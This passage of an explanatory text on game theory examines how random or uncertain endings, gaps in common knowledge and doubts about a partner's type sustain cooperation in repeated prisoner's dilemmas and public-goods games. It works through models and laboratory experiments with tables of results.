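expected discounted rounds. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not estimates from the literature. If π = 0.1 and β = 0.95, the contribution is 1.9, above the minimum of 1 that cooperation needs with the running payoffs. This would be enough even if the only alternative were for the game to end immediately after the present round. Cheating would gain 2 points, but the 10% chance of an endless future would make the expected loss 3.8.

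| Value of the next round (β) | Expected discounted rounds when π = 0.1 | Lowest π that supports cooperation by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.010 |

The required chance of an endless game depends heavily on the players' patience. It is just over 1% at β = 0.99 and 25% at β = 0.8.

A small chance of "never" also removes the problem of a latest date. If the game will either stop after round 50 or continue forever, players who reach round 50 do not know that it is the last, so backward induction cannot begin. They still assign a probability of 0.1 to the game continuing forever, which is enough for cooperation when β = 0.95.

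Surviving a round is evidence that the end may never come. Suppose π = 0.2 and the hazard is 0.3 if the game is one that ends. The overall hazard in the first round is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "never" after n survived rounds is

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7ⁿ).

| Rounds survived | Probability of "never" | Overall hazard in the next round | Expected discounted further rounds (β = 0.95) |
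|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 17.3 |

The hazard halves after five rounds because the players have learned more about which kind of game they are in, not because the game has changed. Each round that passes without the game ending gives them a stronger reason to keep cooperating.

Survival does not always lower the hazard, though. Suppose there is again a 20% chance that the end never comes, but the remaining 80% is split equally among the first ten rounds. The probability of "never" rises from 0.20 in round one to 0.71 in round ten. But the hazard also rises, from 0.08 to 0.29, because the remaining chance of an end is spread over fewer rounds. The hazard drops to zero only after round ten. A forecast that advanced AI will arrive within ten years or not at all would follow this pattern.

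It is a strong claim that any human relationship will literally never end. Assuming only that it won't end for a thousand rounds barely changes the value of the future, because at β = 0.95 later rounds are worth almost nothing today. But if it is common knowledge among the players that the game will stop by then, there is a latest date again, and strict backward induction rules out cooperation from the first round.

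## How small a doubt about the last round is enough?

A latest possible end date rules out cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma only if it is common knowledge. Two players can both know exactly when their game will end and still cooperate for most of it, because each may be unsure what the other knows.

Suppose that Ann and Bob play with the running payoffs, and that a die normally decides when the game ends. This time, the organiser has privately told Ann that it will last exactly four rounds. This rarely happens, so Bob will assume that the die decides unless he hears otherwise. Ann's computer emails the news to Bob's, which automatically confirms receipt. Ann's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has the same small chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. (The example adapts a story that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989.)

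If the first email gets lost, only Ann knows which round is the last. She defects in round four, and Bob cooperates until then. If the first email arrives but Bob's reply gets lost, both know which round is the last. Bob also knows that Ann will defect in round four whatever he does, so he defects in round three.

Ann has received no reply and cannot tell which of the two emails was lost. Hers is slightly more likely, since Bob's computer replies only if her email arrives, so she thinks there is at least an even chance that Bob did not get it. If he did not, cooperating in round three earns her 8 points over the last two rounds and defecting earns 6. If he did, cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 2. She should cooperate as long as the chance that he did not get it is at least one third.

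The same calculation applies at each later stage of the exchange. In the resulting equilibrium, every email that arrives moves the first defection one round earlier.

| Emails that arrive | What the players know about the last round | First defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only Ann knows it | Round 4 |
| 1 | Both know it | Round 3 |
| 2 | Each knows that the other knows it | Round 2 |
| 3 | Bob also knows that Ann knows that he knows it | Round 1 |

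Game theorists call a fact mutual knowledge of order one if everybody knows it, of order two if everybody also knows that everybody knows it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if it is mutual knowledge of every order. Ann and Bob could gain common knowledge of the game's length by hearing the organiser announce it to both of them at once, but no finite number of emails would give it to them.

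If a game lasts 1,000 rounds and one email in a hundred gets lost, both players know the length 99% of the time. An average of 99 emails arrive, so cooperation lasts for about 900 rounds. If the length were announced publicly, backward induction would rule out cooperation in every round.

### Almost common knowledge

Bob's ignorance in this example is rare but severe, because if he misses the first email he has no idea how long the game will last. Abraham Neyman proved in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) that a much milder doubt can be enough. In the games he considered, the number of rounds, T, is close to common knowledge in three ways:

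- The players always know T to within a fixed margin, K.
- With probability 1 − ε, they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual of order εT.
- T has a finite average, and its deviation from that average is exponentially small.

Suppose T is 1,000 and ε is 0.01. The players know the exact length 99% of the time and have mutual knowledge of it to order ten. Backward induction needs one order of mutual knowledge for each round, so it applies only to the last ten rounds, not to the first 990.

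The condition on the average rules out games like the die game, whose length varies widely. A game that meets the condition almost always lasts as long as everybody expects.

Players who each know the game's length to within a fixed margin can still fail to agree on a latest date. If the margin is five rounds, for example, one player may be sure that the game will end by round 1,005 but think that the other allows for 1,010, and that the other thinks the first allows for 1,015. The players have no latest date in common if these beliefs about beliefs continue upwards without limit.

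This openness is essential in the prisoner's dilemma. If two players have common knowledge that their game lasts 1,000 rounds with probability 0.999 and 1,001 rounds otherwise, they have very little doubt about its length by most measures. But they still defect from round one, because it is common knowledge that the game will end by round 1,001. The probability of error matters less than whether the chain of beliefs about beliefs has an upper limit.

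Neyman's theorem extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma to any one-shot game. A finitely repeated version of the game with this kind of doubt has subgame-perfect equilibria that come as close as desired to any feasible outcome giving each player at least what it could secure alone. The folk theorem gives the same range for endless games, and both theorems allow too many outcomes to predict much. Neyman's theorem establishes that some patterns of belief very close to common knowledge permit cooperation, but the example of the players with a limit of 1,001 rounds shows that not all such patterns do. The theorem also doesn't establish that players who can cooperate will.

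### Partners who know when they will leave

More ordinary gaps in knowledge can also stop the unravelling. Players in the die game have no idea how long it will last, but it can be enough that each player has information the other lacks.

*Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games* (Renault, 1997) models a game in which each of two players knows an upper limit on the game's length but thinks there is some chance that the other overestimates the length. If the players give enough weight to future payoffs and enough rounds remain, they can sustain any outcome that both strictly prefer to an equilibrium of the single round. Friedman's theorem covers the same outcomes in endless games.

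In Salmi's model, the doubt arises because two colleagues work together until one of them leaves, and each knows only their own leaving date. In each round, either colleague can help the other. Suppose that helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 3. The colleagues use a trigger strategy, in which each helps until their own last round unless someone has already failed to help.

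If the two dates are independent, this works whenever the chance that both stay for another round is at least one third, the ratio of the cost to the benefit. The condition would be the same if neither knew their own date. A colleague with two rounds left knows that the partner will probably stay longer and that the partner expects the collaboration to continue. Helping now therefore secures the partner's help in the next round, when the colleague can give nothing back. If both dates were public, neither would ever help.

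The trigger strategy can fail when a single event, such as the end of a big contract, might make both colleagues leave at the same time. A colleague with two rounds left then suspects that the partner also has two rounds left and will stop helping in the next round whatever the colleague does now. In Salmi's model, the two departure dates coincide with probability α and are otherwise independent. With these payoffs, the strategy can work only if α is below one half.

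Yet she proves in her main theorem that cooperation remains possible for every α below 1, even 0.999. As the chance of leaving in any given round approaches zero, the average payoff approaches that of constant cooperation. The punishment for any failure to help is still that neither colleague helps again, but colleagues close to their own deadline now randomise between helping and stopping.

### How the randomising works

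In a variant of Salmi's model, a firm will close on a certain date, and each worker has independently heard the date with probability 0.9. Workers who haven't heard it think the firm may go on indefinitely, and they help as long as their partner does.

An informed worker will randomise only if helping and stopping are equally good. The worker loses 1 point now by helping, but gains 3 points in the next round if the partner helps in both this round and the next. So, given that the partner has helped so far, the chance that it helps in both rounds must be exactly one third.

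In the last round, only an uninformed partner helps, and the probability of that is 0.1. For an informed worker to be indifferent one round earlier, the probability that the partner is still helping with two rounds to go must be three times that, or 0.3. By the same reasoning, it must be 0.9 with four rounds to go. Another step would take it above 1, so the randomising starts there. Working forwards from the last round in which everybody still helps gives the probabilities for the rounds in between.

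| Rounds left after this one | Chance that the partner is still helping | Chance that a partner who is still helping has not heard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 |

The longer a worker keeps helping near the end, the more likely it seems that the worker has not heard which round is last, so an informed worker may go on helping too. A doubt that began at 10% grows large enough by the end to make one more round of help worthwhile. Doubt about a partner's character, rather than about what the partner knows, can work in a similar way.

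Smaller doubts require a longer period of randomising, but only slightly longer, because the required probability triples every two rounds. If ε is the chance that the partner has not heard, the period lasts roughly

2 ln(1/ε) / ln 3

rounds before the last, rounded down to an even number. For other payoffs, the ratio of benefit to cost replaces the 3.

| Chance that the partner has not heard | Rounds of randomising before the last |
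|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 |
| 1 in a million | 24 |

These figures do not depend on how long the game lasts. If the firm closes after a thousand rounds, a one-in-a-million doubt puts cooperation at risk in only the last 25.

The doubt can also be one-sided. In another of Salmi's variants, one partner knows when they will leave, and the other has probably heard the date. The partner who stays builds a reputation by continuing to help as though they hadn't heard the date.

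Salmi expects this result to fail where partners learn each other's dates as they wait, or where the dates become more closely synchronised in longer games. In these cases, the period of randomising lengthens with the game and may take up much of it. For cooperation to last, each partner must always see a reasonable chance that the other expects to go on.

She concludes that employers may disrupt teamwork less by telling workers privately about a coming closure than by announcing it to everyone together. Each worker may learn the same date either way, but after a meeting of the whole team, everyone knows that their colleagues have heard it too.

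### A test with two different signals

*Time to Defect* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2007) tested whether people cooperate when they hold different information about when the game ends. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player received a signal giving the true number of rounds, R, and the other received a signal of R − 5. Neither knew which signal they had, and each was to treat both possibilities as equally likely.

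A player with the signal 20 therefore knows the game will end in either round 20 or round 25. The partner's signal is 15 in the first case and 25 in the second. If round 21 arrives, the player knows round 25 is the last, but the partner, whose signal is 25, still thinks the game may continue until round 30.

Each player always knows that the game ends at most five rounds beyond their own signal, so neither doubts that it is finite. Even so, Bruttel and colleagues show that it has cooperative equilibria as well as one in which both players always defect. With the running payoffs, the reasoning goes as follows.

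In round 20, the player with the signal 20 faces an even chance that this is the last round. If it is, the partner has known since round 16 and will defect, so cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. If the game continues, cooperating earns 20 in all, made up of 3 now, 12 over the next four rounds and 5 for defecting in round 25, while defecting now earns 10. Cooperating therefore earns 10 on average and defecting 5.5, so the player should cooperate. The same holds whenever the chance of continuing is above one in eleven.

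From round 21, the player knows which round is the last but keeps cooperating through round 24, because doing so leads the partner to cooperate in round 25 too. Mutual cooperation lasts through the next-to-last round, and only the player with the lower signal defects in the last. If there were a commonly known highest signal, however, the usual unravelling would start from it.

In the experiment, many players cooperated beyond the round given by their own signal. The cooperative equilibrium predicts this, since a player who has passed that round can still gain from a partner who expects the game to go on. But people who do not reason backwards at all would do the same, and people often cooperate for much of a game even when its end is common knowledge.

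Evidence from public-goods games points to a modest effect. In these games, group members choose how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone, although each would earn more by keeping the money. *When does the game end?* (González, Güth and Levati, 2005) compared groups with and without an exact, commonly known last round. Withholding that information did not significantly change average contributions, but endgame effects were less frequent when members had different information about the end. If common knowledge of the end had destroyed cooperation from the first round, removing it should have raised average contributions considerably.

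In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* (Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues, 2019), 384 participants could choose whether to learn the length of their game. Everybody knew it would last between 7 and 17 rounds, so backward induction from round 17 implied constant defection whether or not they learned the length. Pairs where neither player knew the length cooperated more in the first and last rounds than pairs where both did, and they avoided the usual drop at the end. But their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game, and they earned no more on average.

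The decline was steeper when players did not know that their partner had also wanted to remain ignorant. Beliefs about a partner's knowledge therefore seem to matter, as the theory predicts. But players may also have inferred something about their partner's intentions from the choice, since someone who declines to learn which round is last gives up the chance to defect in it. Bruttel and colleagues had also predicted that ignorance could erode cooperation, because any round after the seventh might be the last and players may defect early for fear of being exploited.

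### How much reasoning do the players need?

Few people can follow a claim such as "Bob knows that Ann knows that he knows" through more than a few steps, so tiny gaps in high orders of knowledge probably do not explain much actual cooperation. Players who reason only three or four steps back from the end of a long game will not reason their way to defecting in the first round, even when the end has been publicly announced, so they can cooperate without the tiny doubts Neyman describes. His theorem applies to ideal reasoners, whose defection from round one depends on an assumption that real circumstances almost never satisfy exactly.

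Doubts about whether a partner has heard the news are easier to act on. A colleague using Salmi's simple trigger strategy only has to ask whether helping today will bring help tomorrow. But in Salmi's equilibria for strongly correlated deadlines, informed players must randomise with exactly the probabilities that keep their partners indifferent, and since they are indifferent themselves, they gain nothing by choosing those probabilities over others. The prediction that cooperation breaks down gradually near the end is more plausible than the precise figures.

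Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium in all these versions of the prisoner's dilemma, because no signal about the length makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a partner who always defects. Trying cooperation may still carry little risk. At the start of the game with two signals, a player with the signal 20 loses 1 point by cooperating once if the partner always defects, but can expect to gain about 40 if the partner is a conditional cooperator, so a 2.4% chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is enough to justify trying.

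## Do people cooperate more when the end is random than when it is fixed?

Experimenters have consistently found that a random end prevents the collapse of cooperation that occurs just before a known last round. They disagree about whether it also makes people cooperate more at the start, or on average over the whole game. In one large experiment, people cooperated less when the end was random.

A fair comparison has to hold the length of the game constant. People tend to cooperate more in longer games even when they know which round is the last, so if they cooperate more when the continuation probability, δ, is higher, the reason might only be that the game has more rounds. Dal Bó avoided this problem by pairing each random ending with a fixed game of the same expected length.

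### Two or four rounds, fixed or random

Dal Bó recruited 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die in front of everybody after each round, and the game continued with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.75, so its expected length was two or four rounds. In the other sessions, everybody knew that games would last exactly two or exactly four rounds. All the sessions also included one-round games.

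Participants played up to ten games under each rule, with a new partner every time. Dal Bó arranged the pairings so that a participant's choices could not affect how later partners behaved, which removed any reason to protect a reputation beyond the current game.

His main figures exclude the first three games under each rule, when participants were still learning. In the remaining games, participants cooperated in 38% of their choices when δ was 0.75, which gives an expected length of four rounds, and in 21% when the game lasted exactly four rounds. They cooperated in 27% of their choices when the expected length was two rounds and in 10% when the game lasted exactly two.

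| Round | Cooperation, exactly four rounds | Cooperation, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 34.6% |

Round one gives the cleanest comparison, because at that point both groups expect to play four rounds. The random end raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points in that round. By round four the gap had doubled, since the fixed-end group had no rounds left to play and the random-end group still expected three more. Cooperation in the known last round was almost the same as in one-round games (10.3%). Backward induction roughly predicts behavior in that last round, but it does not explain why a third of participants in the fixed-end games cooperated in the first.

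Cooperation also declined under the random end, from 46% in round one to 25% in round seven. Dal Bó attributes this partly to players punishing earlier defections. He also checked whether people overestimate how long a random game will last, which could have inflated the effect. In an additional experiment, he asked participants to estimate the length, and 93% gave the correct average or a lower number.

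The experiment also tested the cooperation threshold, δ*. With a δ of 0.5, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under only the second of Dal Bó's two sets of payoffs. At that δ, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. In one-round games, the second set did not produce more mutual cooperation than the first.

The stricter risk-dominance threshold is two-thirds for both sets of payoffs, so it cannot explain this difference. Participants seem to have responded to something close to δ* itself. But the stricter threshold may help explain why mutual cooperation reached only 19%, since a δ of 0.5 is well below it. Even at a δ of 0.75, which is above both thresholds, both players cooperated in only 21% to 26% of rounds, and both defected in nearly half.

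Participants' earlier games affected cooperation at least as much as the ending rule did. In games with identical rules and a δ of 0.5, participants cooperated 38% of the time if they had just played games with a δ of 0.75, but only 15% of the time if they had just played one-round games. Dal Bó suggests that earlier games shape which equilibrium players expect in later ones.

### One long game

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found no significant difference in cooperation between random and fixed endings. Each of 80 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played a single long game with one partner. Every pair played at least 22 rounds, and the pairs differed only in what they knew about the end.

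| What the players knew | Cooperation, rounds 1–22 | Cooperation, rounds 1–19 |
|---|---|---|
| The game ends after round 22 | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| It lasts at least 22 rounds | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| After round 22, each further round has a 1 in 6 chance | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| After round 22, each further round has a 5 in 6 chance | 61.3% | 62.4% |

Cooperation was nearly 20 percentage points higher with a random end than with a known one. The gap was slightly larger than Dal Bó's, but it was not statistically significant because there were only ten pairs in each condition and their cooperation rates varied widely. Among the pairs who knew when the game would end, one cooperated in all 44 of its choices and another in just one. The experiment was too small to show whether the ending rule affects average cooperation.

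The experiment was large enough to detect an endgame effect. When players knew which round was the last, cooperation fell significantly in rounds 20, 21 and 22. The other conditions showed no comparable drop, although cooperation drifted down somewhat towards round 22 when the end was random. The endgame effect had little influence on average cooperation with a known end, which rises by only about 2 points if the last three rounds are left out.

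Cooperation was almost identical under the two random endings, although theory predicts a difference. With these payoffs, sustaining cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least about 0.31 (δ*). A 5 in 6 chance of another round is easily high enough, but a 1 in 6 chance is too low for cooperation after round 22, and in theory the unravelling then reaches back to round one. The likely reason for the similar results is that players completed 22 guaranteed rounds before they faced the random ending, so somebody who looks only a few rounds ahead would see no difference between the two games until near the end.

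A later version of the paper, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (Normann and Wallace, 2011), again reports no significant effect of the ending rule on average cooperation, but finds that cooperation increases with the expected length of the game. Normann and Wallace suggest that people may have to play the whole game several times before backward induction has much influence on them.

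Dal Bó's results only partly fit that suggestion. Over the first three games under each rule, cooperation averaged about 31% with four fixed rounds and 32% with a δ of 0.75. By the fifth game, it was 25% with the fixed end and 47% with the random end. In games with an expected length of two rounds, cooperation was higher with the random end from the start, at 28% compared with 20% in the first game and 35% compared with 15% in the third.

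### When partners can respond within seconds

In a game with rounds, a player who defects keeps the whole gain from that round before the partner can respond. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, cut this delay to a second or two. In their main experiment, players could switch between cooperating and defecting by touching a screen, and the computer updated their choices every 0.16 seconds. The 192 participants, in Bologna, each played 23 games, each with a different partner.

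When both players cooperated, each earned 1 point per second, and when both defected, neither earned anything. If only one defected, the defector gained 2 points per second and the cooperator lost 2. Games either lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds or ended at random, after 20 or 60 seconds on average.

In the longer games, players cooperated about two-thirds of the time under both rules. In the shorter games, they cooperated 63% of the time when the end was fixed and 52% when it was random. This difference was statistically significant and in the opposite direction from Dal Bó's result.

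Cooperation still broke down near a known end, on average about 12 seconds before the end of the longer games and 5 seconds before the end of the shorter ones. But players learned to cooperate for longer. In the 60-second games, cooperation broke down 18 seconds before the end in the first six games and only 7 seconds before it in the last five. In games with rounds, people usually learn to defect earlier.

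A known end does less harm to cooperation when players can respond quickly, because defecting then gains them little. Bigoni and colleagues found that cooperators who met a defector at the start typically stopped cooperating after about a second and a half. Someone who defects from the start against such a partner earns roughly 3 points in a 20-second game, compared with 20 points from mutual cooperation. Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea had earlier found that players in 60-second games with a known end cooperated less than half as much when they were limited to eight moves as when they could move almost continuously.

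The totals are about the same when the end is random, so they cannot explain why players cooperated less in the short random games. Bigoni and colleagues think the reason is how people learn. When games with a random end last 20 seconds on average, about 15% are over within 3.2 seconds, before a cooperative partner's response has cancelled the defector's early gain. A player who judges strategies by their results will therefore sometimes see defection do better, even though it does much worse on average.

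They model this using the average points per second in each game, so a two-second game counts as much as a minute-long one. By this measure, defecting against a cooperative partner earns 0.48 points per second in the short random games but only 0.14 in the short fixed ones. From these payoffs, one can also calculate how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate before cooperation looks worthwhile.

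| Game | Confidence needed to cooperate, judging by points per second |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds, fixed | 6% |
| 20 seconds, fixed | 14% |
| 60 seconds on average, random | 21% |
| 20 seconds on average, random | 48% |

Players became more cooperative with experience in all four conditions, but most slowly in the short random games. Bigoni and colleagues estimate that in the last five short random games, about 15% of players still used strategies that start by defecting and never cooperate first, compared with 1% to 7% in the other conditions. The gap might therefore have narrowed if the players had kept playing.

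Another 48 participants played games whose lengths varied exactly as in the short random condition, except that the computer announced each length in advance. They cooperated 57% of the time, roughly midway between the random games and the fixed 20-second games. Their opening choices were clearly more cooperative than in the random games (78% against 66%). Bigoni and colleagues conclude that unpredictable length slows cooperation more than varying length does. The opening choices support this better than the overall averages, in which each factor accounts for about half of the gap between the random and fixed games.

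Bigoni and colleagues also suggest that fast responses can keep prices high in a market with a known end. Two ferry companies on the English Channel raised their prices substantially once it was clear that the Channel Tunnel would take most of their business. If they had been colluding, backward induction would have led them to start undercutting each other. Szymanski, an economist who had studied the case, thought they raised prices because they had less reason to fear the regulator, though he admitted this did not explain why they did not compete with each other.

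### Groups and graded contributions

Most real cooperation involves more than two people and more than two choices, and public-goods experiments come closer to this. For *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* (2024), Anderson, Hicks and Turscak put 180 students at William & Mary in Virginia into groups of four, and each group played one game.

In every round, each member received five tokens. Members earned $1 for each token they kept, while each contributed token paid 50 cents to every member of the group, including the contributor. If everybody contributed everything, they would all earn twice as much as if nobody contributed, but each member lost 50 cents for every token they contributed.

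Some groups knew they would play six rounds, and others knew they would play eleven. For the rest, the roll of a six-sided die after each round gave a 5/6 chance that the game continued, so they could expect to play six rounds on average. Under grim trigger, a player who keeps a token gains 50 cents once and loses $1 in each later round. Full contribution can therefore be an equilibrium if players expect at least half a further round on average, and the groups with random endings could always expect five.

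| Average contribution (out of 5 tokens) | Six rounds | Eleven rounds | Random end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Round 6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Round 11 | – | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Whole game | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Groups under all three rules started by contributing about half of their tokens, and their contributions did not differ significantly in the first five rounds. In round six, contributions collapsed only in the groups for which it was the last round. Groups that knew they had five rounds left contributed about as much as those with a random end, which suggests that contributions fell because the end was near and not because members had tired of contributing.

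Over the whole game, groups with a random end contributed significantly more than the other groups taken together. Only three of the random-end groups were still playing in round eleven, so the last figure in the table is uncertain. However, Anderson and colleagues found that the surviving groups had not been unusually generous from the start.

One of their findings fits poorly with the theory. A random end is supposed to help because players can reward and punish one another later, so members should respond to what the others contribute. Members contributed more after the others had contributed more in the groups with a fixed end, but there was no significant relationship in the groups with a random end. The estimates are imprecise, but they leave open whether the threat of retaliation sustained contributions. Dal Bó's evidence fits the theory better, since 36% of choices were consistent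 with grim trigger when δ was 0.75, compared with 21% in the four-round games.

Anderson and colleagues also compare their results with two earlier public-goods experiments. Tan and Wei (2014) had groups of five play two games, with either ten fixed rounds or a 90% chance of another round each time. Average contributions did not differ significantly, but they dropped steeply near the end only in the fixed games. Lugovskyy and colleagues (2017) compared five fixed rounds with an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and each participant played 15 games. Contributions did not differ significantly across all their treatments, but they were higher with a random end in groups of four.

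Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2004) found a similar pattern in a game about trusting a partner with money. Trust was about the same in the early rounds whether the end was fixed or random, but in the later rounds it was lower when the end was fixed.

The next table gives average cooperation in the main comparisons. For the public-goods experiment, it shows the share of tokens that participants contributed.

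| Experiment | Participants | Games each | Fixed end | Random end | Cooperation, fixed | Cooperation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó | 390 | Up to 10 per rule | 2 rounds | 2 rounds on average | 10% | 27% |
| | | | 4 rounds | 4 rounds on average | 21% | 38% |
| Normann and Wallace | 80 | 1 | 22 rounds | 22 rounds, then a 1 in 6 chance of each further round | 42% | 60% |
| | | | 22 rounds | 22 rounds, then a 5 in 6 chance of each further round | 42% | 61% |
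| Bigoni and colleagues | 192 | 23 | 20 seconds | 20 seconds on average | 63% | 52% |
| | | | 60 seconds | 60 seconds on average | 66% | 67% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 180 | 1 | 6 rounds | 6 rounds on average | 45% | 54% |
| | | | 11 rounds | 6 rounds on average | 38% | 54% |

### How experience changes the effect of δ

To study how people respond to different values of δ, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma with a random end or a single round. The data cover 2,415 participants, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. They show how much a longer expected future affects cooperation, and how this effect changes as people play more games. They include no games with a fixed length of more than one round, so they cannot show whether a random end leads to more cooperation than a fixed one.

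In the 1970s and 1980s, Roth and Murnighan found only weak and inconsistent effects of δ. Their participants played one game at each value of δ, against a pre-programmed strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the newer data to predict how often participants facing the 1978 experiment's payoffs would cooperate in the first round, depending on how many games they had played.

| Game | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
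|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases predicted cooperation by 14 percentage points in the first game and by 61 in the fifteenth. Experience thus makes people cooperate more when the game is likely to be long and less when it is likely to be short.

For these payoffs, δ* is one-third and the risk-dominance threshold is one-half. Predicted cooperation falls with experience when δ is below both thresholds and rises when δ is well above both. When δ equals the risk-dominance threshold, predicted cooperation stays close to 50%. This may be partly a coincidence, because the figures come from a statistical model that does not include either threshold.

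Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is worthwhile despite considerable doubt about what the partner will do. Their earlier experiment, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2007), is consistent with this. With experience, cooperation declined where it could not be an equilibrium, but it did not always increase where it could.

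About 73% of the participants in the pooled data came from experiments run by one or both of the survey's authors, who report that their main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between Dal Bó's results and those of Bigoni and colleagues comes from how quickly players can respond to a defection. In Dal Bó's four-round games, a player who defects in round three keeps a full round's gain, and the partner has only one round left to respond. In Bigoni and colleagues' 20-second games, a partner can respond to most defections with plenty of time left. A known end therefore does little to weaken the threat of punishment, so there is less to gain from making the end random.

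The endgame effect lowers average cooperation more in short games, because the final rounds are a larger share of the game. The last round is a quarter of a four-round game, while the last three rounds are only about a seventh of a 22-round game. But many short games with a random end stop before the players have had time to benefit from cooperating. This drawback seems to have outweighed the benefit of a random end in the fast games but not in Dal Bó's.

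Payoffs also influence cooperation when the end is fixed, although backward induction implies that they should not in a finite prisoner's dilemma. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found in a meta-analysis and a new experiment that payoffs significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start of finite games. Payoffs that favour cooperation may therefore raise it whether the end is random or fixed, so a comparison of the two based on one set of payoffs does not reliably show how large the difference would be under another.

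The number of players has had no clear effect on whether people cooperate more when the end is random. Lugovskyy and colleagues found that groups of four cooperated more with a random end than a fixed one, but this difference did not appear across their whole experiment, which included pairs. Their study is not enough to establish that a random end helps larger groups more.

Reinhard Selten and two colleagues raised a more basic objection in 1997. No experiment can continue forever, and participants know this, so a random end in the laboratory still has a latest possible date. Anderson and colleagues ran into this problem when three of their groups played for so long that the experimenters had to change the probability of stopping to 5/6 after ten or eleven rounds. In theory, a latest date is enough to destroy cooperation. But in most of these experiments, participants behaved quite differently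 near a known last round than at the same point in a game with a random end, so a vague and distant limit does not seem to influence them much.

Experience may matter most for applying these results outside the laboratory. In Dal Bó's games with an expected length of four rounds, a lasting gap in cooperation between the two rules appeared only from the fourth game, and participants started each game with a new partner. People or organisations that face an important relationship only once are more like participants in their first game, whose cooperation responded only weakly to δ in the pooled data.

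## Why do people cooperate before a known end and defect before an unknown one?

Participants in these experiments depart from the theory in two ways. Many cooperate in games whose last round is known, although backward induction implies that they should defect from the start. And when a game has a constant chance of ending after each round, cooperation tends to fall over time, although the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same. Cooperating before a known end can be rational for a player who is slightly unsure what kind of player the partner is. The decline in games with random endings seems to come partly from people's own ideas about when a game is due to end.

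### A small chance that the partner always reciprocates

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) kept the known last round but made one player slightly unsure whether the other was selfish. In a three-round example, Ann is selfish and Bob knows it. Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to be selfish or committed to grim trigger, in which case he would cooperate even in the last round if nobody had defected.

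A selfish Bob does best by hiding his selfishness for one round. If he defects in round one, Ann learns that he is selfish, both defect from then on, and he scores 5, 1 and 1, a total of 7. If he cooperates in round one, as a committed Bob would, Ann is still unsure about him in round two and cooperates again. He defects in that round and scores 3, 5 and 1 over the three rounds, a total of 9.

Ann expects a selfish Bob to do this, and she chooses her plan accordingly.

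| Ann's plan | Total if Bob is committed | Total if Bob is selfish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate twice, then defect | 11 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Cooperate once, then defect | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Always defect | 7 | 7 | 7 |

So if the chance that Bob is committed is at least three in seven, Ann cooperates for two rounds and even a selfish Bob cooperates for one.

In longer games, a much smaller chance that the other player is committed is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Kreps and colleagues assume that a committed player uses tit-for-tat. Ann can cooperate until Bob defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Compared with constant mutual defection, this strategy loses her at most 1 point if Bob is selfish and gains her 2 points a round if he is committed. With a 1% chance that he is committed and 1,000 rounds to go, she can expect to gain at least 19 points.

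A selfish Bob can share in this gain by imitating tit-for-tat, because a player who copies the partner's last move never finishes more than 5 points behind. If he defects first, he gains at most 4 points over mutual defection and gives himself away. If p is the chance that Bob is committed, the proof implies that with the running payoffs a selfish Bob will keep up the imitation as long as more than

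6/p + 2

rounds remain. That is 62 rounds if the chance is one in ten and 602 if it is one in a hundred, however long the game is. Ann may still defect now and then, but Kreps and colleagues show that the total number of rounds in which either player defects also has a limit that does not depend on the game's length.

These limits are very loose. For one set of payoffs, the formula allows defection in any of the last ten rounds even when Bob is certain to play tit-for-tat, although Ann would then defect only in the last. But the result is stronger than the earlier ones in one respect, because permanent mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium if the game is long enough. With a random end, or doubt about the number of rounds, cooperation is possible but permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium too.

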